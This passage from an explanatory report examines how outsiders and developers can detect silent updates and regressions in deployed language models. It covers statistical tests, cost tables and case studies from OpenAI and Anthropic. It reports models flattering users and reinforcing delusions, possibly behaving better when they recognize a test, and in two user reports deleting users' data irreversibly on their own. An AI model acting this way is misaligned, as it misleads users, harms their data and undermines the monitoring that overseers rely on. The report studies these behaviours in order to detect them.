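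To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps five that produce more than one reply. The auditor then sends each of these prompts 50 times to record its normal mix of replies. Each later check takes 15 requests, three per prompt. The test statistic is the total variation distance between the old and new replies, averaged over the five prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares.

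Suppose a prompt normally gives two tokens equally often. By chance, three new replies will all be the same token a quarter of the time, which gives a distance of 0.5. This happens on all five prompts at once in only about one in 1,000 checks, but an hourly monitor that raised an alarm after a single such reading would still give a false alarm about every six weeks.

On live services, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two others may reflect a similar swap. The remaining five have no confirmed explanation, so the share of false alarms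 is unknown.

### Cheaper and costlier tests

An auditor can use even fewer requests if the service returns log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to its top few tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It averages each token's log probability over several requests and measures how much these averages differ between two periods. A permutation test then shuffles the requests between the periods many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large.

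One study used log probabilities to monitor 189 services hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and two didn't answer. The method's main limitation is that only 23% of reachable services returned log probabilities. The study suggests that CUSUM charts might improve on its simple alarm rule.

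*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole passages of text. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the service and collects about ten replies to each, along with as many from a reference, such as the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the service and the reference are the same model, a reply from the service and one from the reference should match as often as two replies from the same source.

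This test can reveal that a service never offered the model it advertised. Of 31 services for Meta's Llama models, 11 differed from the weights Meta published. In simulations, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports detection rates below 20%, and usually close to 5%, for smaller quantized models. It also reports that differences in the software that runs a model can produce false results.

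The next table compares the methods on slightly modified versions of small open models. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What the auditor reads | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border inputs | One token per reply | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing | Replies of 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
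| Model equality testing at temperature zero | Replies at the lowest temperature | 0.88 | $67 |

The second and third rows come from the 2025 study and the others from the 2026 one, which used more models and a wider range of changes. The same research group led both studies and developed the two cheapest methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

None of these methods shows what changed, since new server hardware can set off an alarm as easily as new weights can. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using alarms to start a fuller investigation, but nobody outside the company can query the old version after a silent update, so the auditor must already have saved that version's replies to the questions that matter. With those replies, the auditor could also run a test like Richter and colleagues' betting test.

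### Prime numbers in 2023

An early attempt to measure such changes shows how easily an outsider can misread them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. By June, GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code. The most widely reported result was that GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

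Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published on AI Snake Oil, that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the score fell sharply even though, in their view, neither version could do the task. They agreed that the model behaved differently but saw no evidence that it had become less capable.

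The study's abstract now reports that GPT-4 distinguished primes from composites with 84% accuracy in March and 51% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% if half the numbers were prime. The June score is close to that, which fits the criticism of the June version, but the March version seems to have done more than guess.

If a test for misbehavior contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and an update that makes the model more willing to answer any question looks like a loss of safety. Adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones would distinguish a loss of safety from a general increase in willingness to answer.

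### ChatGPT-5 in August and October

A more recent comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger change in behavior. It tested how models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back.

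In early October 2025, researchers ran a test based on the SpiralBench benchmark on ChatGPT-5, using the API of OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. They compared the results with SpiralBench's own run from mid-August, which used the same model name and the same 14 opening prompts. Harmful behaviors were roughly ten times as common as helpful ones in August, but in October helpful behaviors were more common by a similar factor.

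The results for GPT-4o hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in the test procedure is less likely to have caused the reversal. Fourteen conversations are very few, but the change was large enough to be visible. Nobody can tell from only two dates when in those weeks the change happened or whether it was sudden.

It is also unclear how much of this change ordinary users experienced. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the October test by hand on the ChatGPT website, they found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the website showed more harmful behavior than the API. OpenAI's documentation presents these API models as a way to evaluate the models behind the website, so an outsider could easily assume that the two behave alike.

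### Measuring the smallest detectable change

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks how large a change in behavior has to be before a fixed set of questions can detect it. His instrument measures a model's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. Thirty questions test whether the model declines power or resources it doesn't need, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six paraphrases. A third set contains 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model classifies the replies, and drift is the change in the percentage classified as aligned.

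Before looking for drift, Kaplan compared two samples of replies from the same model as a null test. On the questions about power and resources, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

The smallest detectable drift here means 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. It was about 3 to 11 percentage points for the first two sets of questions and 11 to 23 for the harmful requests. Halving it takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would help little, because most of the noise comes from the model's own randomness.

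Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. For Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, the questions about power and resources gave these results:

| Harmful share of the training data | Drop in aligned answers, reasoning on | Drop in aligned answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 points (not detectable) | 15 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points (not detectable) | 30 points |
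| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

Reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment, even 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop at 75% from 21 points to 5. An outsider should therefore test a model with reasoning both on and off where the service allows it. Otherwise, a later change to the default reasoning setting could expose behavior the test missed.

Kaplan argues that the classifier's biases cancel out because the same classifier grades both versions. But a model update can change any grader's error rates, including this classifier's, and a null test can't detect the change because both of its samples come from the same version. Kaplan also didn't test closed models or real updates by a provider.

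Repeating the test creates the false-alarm problem that Pocock described. An auditor who ran all three sets of questions every week and tested each result at the 5% level should expect about eight significant changes a year from an unchanged model. Smaller tests without a null test are even harder to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. One model's code passed every test one day and failed one the next day, which they took as a sign of a silent change. But a prompt that fails at random 10% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of passing five runs and then failing at least once in the next five. The researchers acknowledge they chose their thresholds by intuition.

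### A thousand ordinary prompts

For a behavior as rare as the one in the running example, even a well-calibrated test of this size would usually show nothing. Suppose an outsider sends 1,000 ordinary prompts before an update and the same 1,000 after it, and the update doubles the failure rate from 10 to 20 per 100,000. The expected number of failures is 0.1 before the update and 0.2 after it. The outsider has a 90% chance of seeing no failures before the update, an 82% chance of seeing none after it, and a 74% chance of seeing none in either set. When the counts differ, the old version has more failures about a third of the time.

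Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same standard, distinguishing 10 failures per 100,000 from 20 takes about 235,000 replies from each version. At $12 per million output tokens, replies of 500 tokens would cost about $1,400 per version before grading. A research group could afford this, but it would also need that many prompts resembling ordinary traffic, perhaps from public collections of chats.

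Sending the same 1,000 prompts 235 times each is not a substitute for sending 235,000 different prompts, because failures may be concentrated in a few prompts. If the model fails half the time on one ordinary prompt in 5,000 and never on the rest, its overall failure rate is 10 per 100,000. A set of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of the prompts that cause failures, in which case repeating the set would never produce one.

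### Prompts that provoke the behavior

Outsiders choose prompts that are likely to make the model misbehave. If the model misbehaves in 10% of its replies to these prompts before an update and 20% after it, about 200 independent replies from each version are enough to detect the difference. Ordinary prompts would require over 1,000 times as many replies.

But when the failure rate doubles on these prompts, the everyday rate may rise by much less. Each kind of conversation adds to the everyday rate its share of traffic multiplied by its failure rate. Suppose the everyday rate is 10 failures per 100,000 turns, and conversations like those in the test make up one turn in 2,000 and fail 10% of the time. They account for 5 of the 10 failures, so if their failure rate doubles and nothing else changes, the everyday rate rises to 15. If they make up only one turn in 20,000, it rises to 10.5. An outsider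 can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because only the company can see the traffic.

The same caution applies to absolute rates. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 on the website still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn, but the conversations were about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. They also note that they didn't calibrate their simulated user against real users.

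Provocative prompts can suggest that misbehavior rose when it fell, or the reverse. OpenAI's challenging prompts were little better than chance at predicting the direction of large changes between releases. The model may also recognize such prompts as a test and behave better than it does with real users. Kaplan had two language models rate how likely his questions were to come from a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. He found no sign that this affected his results, but could not rule it out.

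## Would these methods have caught the known regressions sooner?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of four episodes in which a deployed model or product got worse. The companies took between three days and about four months to recognize the problem or trace its cause. None of the accounts gives the rate of the unwanted behavior before and after the change, so any estimate of how quickly a chart would have detected the change depends on assumed rates.

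### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and completed it on Friday. It watched early usage and user feedback for the next two days, and says that by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore recognized the problem three days after the rollout began and had everyone back on the earlier version after about five.

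The first warning came before the release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to launch because of these users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong. After the launch, the public evidence consisted mostly of screenshots. VentureBeat (2025) describes one in which ChatGPT called a joke business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

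A more sensitive test for a drop in user approval might not have helped, because approval may have risen. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favor agreeable replies. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 10% of the replies they rate, and the company runs a CUSUM designed to catch a rise to 12%. If a flattering update lowers the share to 8%, the chart falls about three times as steeply as before and spends even more time at zero.

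A chart designed to detect a drop in thumbs-down ratings could have been useful. With one false alarm a year and 10,000 ratings a day, it would catch a drop from 10% to 8% in about eight hours. An unexplained jump in approval after an update that trained the model on those same ratings is a good reason to read some conversations, though it doesn't prove that the model has become sycophantic.

The alternative is to count sycophantic replies directly. OpenAI has published no rates, so suppose the update raised the share of sycophantic replies from 2% to 4%, and the company graded 10,000 turns a day without errors. A CUSUM with one false alarm a year would catch the change after about 1,140 turns, or roughly three hours.

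A gradual rollout would delay detection. If the new version's share of traffic grew steadily over 24 hours, a chart of all traffic would trigger an alarm after about 18 hours, and a chart of only the new version's turns would do so after about 11. If the company took all 10,000 of its daily sampled turns from the new version, the delay would again be about three hours. In each case the alarm would come by Friday, two days before OpenAI recognized the problem.

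The advantage depends on how common the behavior is. At the much lower rates in the running example, the chart takes 2.8 days to raise an alarm, even with 50,000 graded turns a day. The alarm would then have come around Sunday, by which time OpenAI's staff had reached the same conclusion from user feedback.

Sycophancy was probably more common than a few replies in 100,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company was grading a random sample of live replies for sycophancy by August 2025. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users of GPT-5's main model than for users of the most recent GPT-4o, and 75% less common for paid users. These reductions would have been difficult to estimate if sycophantic replies had been that rare.

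An evaluation before release might have been enough to catch the regression. On OpenAI's new offline test for sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, a 64% reduction that is close to the change in live traffic. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. A model trained this way may learn to avoid the flattery that the grader detects while keeping other forms. If OpenAI used a similar grader to measure live traffic, the 69% and 75% reductions found there could overstate the improvement.

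### Claude in August and September 2025

The three infrastructure bugs that affected Claude in the summer of 2025 caused a regression in quality, not misbehavior. The routing error began on August 5, and users started to complain early that month. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after complaints became more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix for the routing error 30 days after the onset, on September 4, and the fix reached the last cloud platform by September 18.

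Meanwhile, two other bugs had appeared. On August 25, a misconfigured server began inserting Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies and syntax errors into code. Another change exposed a compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most probable next token. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved issues on September 9. Three days later, the company added that the second issue had also affected Claude Opus 3.

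Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted replies were. Suppose 5% of ordinary replies and 10% of misrouted ones fail some quality check. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only from 5% to 5.04%. Even a chart designed for exactly this increase, with a perfectly known baseline and 50,000 graded turns a day, would take about a month to catch it. With 16% misrouted, the rate would be 5.8%, and a chart designed for that increase would take about six hours. However, the share reached 16% only in the worst hour of August 31.

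Separating requests by server makes the early stage of the error much easier to detect. The misrouted requests would make up 400 of the 50,000 graded turns a day, and their failure rate would have doubled. A chart of these requests alone would raise an alarm after about 330 turns, or 20 hours. But a company that thought to track short requests on long-context servers would hardly need a grader, because no such requests were supposed to be there and simply counting them would have exposed the error.

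Counting affected users would also have revealed a larger problem than counting requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Because the bad replies came in clusters, a chart would have needed a higher threshold.

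Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a benchmark scores only the final result, a model that makes an error and then corrects it still passes. A grader that checks every turn could count the error. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported. An automated grader might work within such rules, but people would have to read the flagged turns to produce a chart of human-confirmed failures.

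The corrupted characters were much easier to detect, because a fixed rule can find Thai script in a reply to an English question with very few mistakes. Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment process. The company dealt with this fault faster in some models than in others. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes an incident notice giving the degraded period for Opus 4.1 as 56.5 hours, ending on August 28, but corrupted output from Sonnet 4 continued until September 2. When an alarm goes off for one model, a company should therefore check the others that run on the same kind of server.

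### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 were also about quality. The lower reasoning setting stayed in place for 34 days from March 4, the caching bug lasted 15 days, and the limit on reply length lasted four days. Users started complaining soon after the first change, and Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March.

A chart would have added little in the case of the reasoning setting. Anthropic had deliberately lowered it from high to medium effort because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen, and the company's tests had already shown a slight loss of intelligence at medium effort. The company had misjudged how much users would mind, and it learned this from their feedback.

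The caching bug is a better case for monitoring. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a chart of all sessions would have diluted its effect. Anthropic's staff also had trouble reproducing it, because an unrelated change to the display of the model's reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. But every affected request also failed to find its earlier text in the cache, and a computer could count these cache misses without a grader. Anthropic believes they are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions could have pointed to the fault, which took Anthropic more than a week to find and confirm.

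The line in the system prompt passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Small evaluations easily miss a change of this size. If the drop was from 70% of tasks solved to 67%, an ordinary comparison would need about 3,800 tasks per version to detect it 80% of the time. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

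The changes also overlapped, so a single chart could have missed a later one. If an alarm had gone off in early March and Anthropic had left the lower reasoning setting in place, the chart would have stayed above its threshold and couldn't have signaled the caching bug three weeks later. To detect the bug, Anthropic would have had to restart the chart with the new, worse rate as its baseline.

Anthropic could have compared Claude Code with its API, which none of the three changes affected. API customers used the same models without Claude Code's settings and prompt, so if quality fell only in Claude Code, the fault was probably in the product. API and Claude Code customers have different tasks, which makes this comparison less reliable than a randomized holdback group, but it would still have directed engineers away from the model's weights.

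### Counting complaints

In both of Anthropic's episodes, the first sign was a rise in complaints, which the company couldn't distinguish from normal variation. A company can also put complaints on a CUSUM chart. Suppose it receives 100 a day about the quality of replies, and a bug raises this to 120. If people complain independently of each other, a chart designed to detect that increase, with one false alarm a year, would do so in about three days.

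However, public complaints are rarely independent, because one widely shared post can prompt many others to report the same thing. If complaints arrive in groups of five, the chart gives a false alarm every four or five days instead of once a year. Raising the threshold to get back to one false alarm a year increases the average detection delay from three days to about ten. This may partly explain why Anthropic took weeks to act on complaints that turned out to be justified.

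Complaints can also increase without a serious fault. Willison considered the Opus 4.1 incident notable because complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a less clear case. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, increasingly reported worse results around the launch of a new model in September 2025. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a problem in its own use of the tool or in its main product metrics. In late October, it assigned a group of engineers to investigate full time for a week.

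The team found several small causes rather than one large one. Results were slightly worse on some older hardware. In long sessions, Codex summarizes the conversation so far to make room for more, and accuracy declined with each summary. A growing share of sessions used these summaries, so some of the overall decline may have come from a change in how people used the tool. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which it believes affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

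The engineers needed more detail about each complaint, so they changed the feedback command to let them trace a report to the exact hardware that had produced the reply. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Tibo writes that the aim was to collect enough feedback to flag anomalies in any server cluster or type of hardware. With reports divided this way, engineers could notice a sudden concentration on one cluster even if a popular post had increased reports across all of them.

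### OpenAI's goblins

The fourth episode concerns a mostly harmless habit that OpenAI measured early. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not consider these increases especially alarming at the time.

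The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a second analysis led OpenAI to the cause. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that tended to favor replies containing the creatures. It retired the personality in mid-March, about four months after the first measurement. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was in training, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex.

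A program can search every reply for a word with very little computation. Suppose "goblin" originally appeared in 10 of every 100,000 replies. With 50,000 replies a day, a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling would catch the 175% rise in a little over a day. If "gremlin" had been equally common, its 52% rise would have taken more than eight days to catch, because it is barely above the chart's break-even point. Searching all 10 million replies a day would catch the rise in "goblin" in about 18 minutes.

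The company also wouldn't have to guess which word to watch, because it could chart 50,000 words at once and set the thresholds for one false alarm a year among all of them. For a word as common as "goblin" in this example, the delay would be only about 35 minutes. But a new model is likely to use thousands of words more or less often than the old one, so most of the alarms would reflect real but unimportant changes. Someone would still have to pick out "goblin" as the word that deserved attention.

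Dividing the data by personality would have made that decision easier. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common there as in other responses. At an overall rate of 10 per 100,000, the rate would be about 267 per 100,000 under "Nerdy" and 3.4 elsewhere. A difference this large is strong evidence against a general fashion among users, and it led OpenAI to examine the training of one personality.

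Separate charts can also speed up detection, though the gain depends on how the company samples. Suppose the rate doubles only under "Nerdy", which raises the overall rate from 10 to 16.7 per 100,000. A chart of 50,000 daily turns from all traffic would take about 5.4 days to catch the change. Charting the 1,250 "Nerdy" turns in that sample separately would cut the delay to about 3.8 days. If the company instead drew 10,000 of its 50,000 daily turns from "Nerdy" conversations, the delay would fall to about 16 hours.

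A behavior may affect groups other than the one in which it is most common. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the "Nerdy" prompt as with it. OpenAI attributes this spread partly to reusing the model's own replies as training examples. Because the diagnosis came late, the habit also reached the next model, so it affected more than the people using the product at the time.

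### Was measurement the bottleneck?

These episodes give some support to the view that companies lacked measurements rather than statistical methods. In the hypothetical GPT-4o case, the number of sycophantic replies in a daily sample of 10,000 would rise from 200 to 400. Since the standard deviation at the old rate is about 14, an ordinary bar chart would have shown the change. OpenAI had no such count because its deployment evaluations didn't cover sycophancy. In the routing case, better statistics would have helped little with a measure averaged over all traffic, but a count by server type would have revealed the error.

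The goblins don't fit this view as well. OpenAI had the measurement in November but didn't look for the cause until the habit was much more obvious. In April 2025, its testers had also warned it, but it gave more weight to the A/B test. In both cases the company had relevant evidence but no rule for when to act on it. Since the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI has committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

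Statistical methods matter more when the behavior is rare, as in the running example, or the data are noisy. Complaint counts need a threshold that allows for copied complaints, and a company that charts thousands of words needs to control the total number of false alarms.

A rival view is that companies should rely mainly on user reports, because users find problems that nobody thought to track. Good evidence supports this view too. User complaints led to the investigations of both Claude regressions, and complaints about something else led OpenAI to its first count of goblins. No company would have listed goblins, or forgetfulness after an hour's break, in advance as behaviors to track.

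But users report only what they notice and dislike. Many people enjoy flattery, and the A/B test of the GPT-4o update suggested that users liked the model that OpenAI later withdrew. Someone whose doubts or delusions a model has endorsed may be especially unlikely to complain. Users are also unlikely to notice when a model presents a calculation as a search. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of misbehavior that pleases or deceives users.

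The two sources work best in sequence. The company can learn from a user report what to count, then use a grader to measure it in stored conversations from before and after the update. If a behavior has risen from 2% to 4% of turns, about 1,900 graded turns from each version are enough for a test with a 1% chance of a false positive and a 10% chance of missing the change. A company that wrote a grader for flattery on the Friday of the GPT-4o rollout could have had a result the same day if the grader was reliable and the company had kept the old conversations.

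### Later updates

OpenAI has since published more comparisons between versions. In October 2025, it compared the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one it deployed on October 3. The update was meant to improve how the model responds to people in distress, and OpenAI says it reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The update may help explain why Kirgis and colleagues found much less harmful behavior from ChatGPT-5 in early October than in mid-August, although they tested the model through an API.

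User feedback was again the main source of information after the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that the team spent 24 hours reading feedback, analyzing usage and talking to users, then acknowledged several problems, including that some multi-agent workflows had become worse. There were also two reports that the model had irreversibly deleted users' data on its own. Two reports are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they are enough to justify investigating harm this serious. OpenAI had already described a comparable case in the model's system card.

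A more recent update shows that a company can measure a regression before an update and release the model anyway. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new version had a higher rate of factual errors on all six metrics, though the rates were still lower than those of the August model. The score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and the score on a mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68.

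The new mental health score had a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is about 2.2 times its own standard error, which is moderately strong evidence of a real decline. Infobae also reports that the AI news site Mixed criticized OpenAI's release note for containing no comparative results on flattery. The public could therefore see figures for some of the update's side effects, but the note gave none for reducing flattery, which was one of the update's main purposes.

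No developer appears to have published its rule for deciding that a live misbehavior rate has risen. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. After the Claude Code complaints, it promised that any change that might make the model less capable would get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before wider release. Neither account gives an alarm threshold, an acceptable number of false alarms or the number of turns graded each day, so outsiders can't calculate how large a rise the company would miss.

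The table compares the four episodes. The delays run from the onset to the events named.

| Episode | Onset | First signal | Recognition | Fix | Delay | What a chart would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch | April 27 | New system prompt on April 27, rollback from April 28 | 3 days to recognition, about 5 to full rollback | A grader for sycophancy |
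| Claude routing error (quality) | August 5, 2025 | User reports in early August | Investigation from late August | September 4, on all platforms by September 18 | 30 days to the first fix | Counts by server type |
| Claude Code changes (quality) | March 4, March 26 and April 16, 2026 | User reports in March | Investigation from early March, causes found by April 20 | April 7, April 10 and April 20 | 34, 15 and 4 days to each fix | Separate data for resumed sessions, cache misses and a new baseline after each change |
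| OpenAI's goblins | November 2025 or earlier | User complaints about tone | Rise measured in November, cause found after GPT-5.4 | "Nerdy" retired in mid-March 2026, but GPT-5.5 needed a further instruction | About 4 months to the first fix | Counts by personality and a rule for when to investigate |
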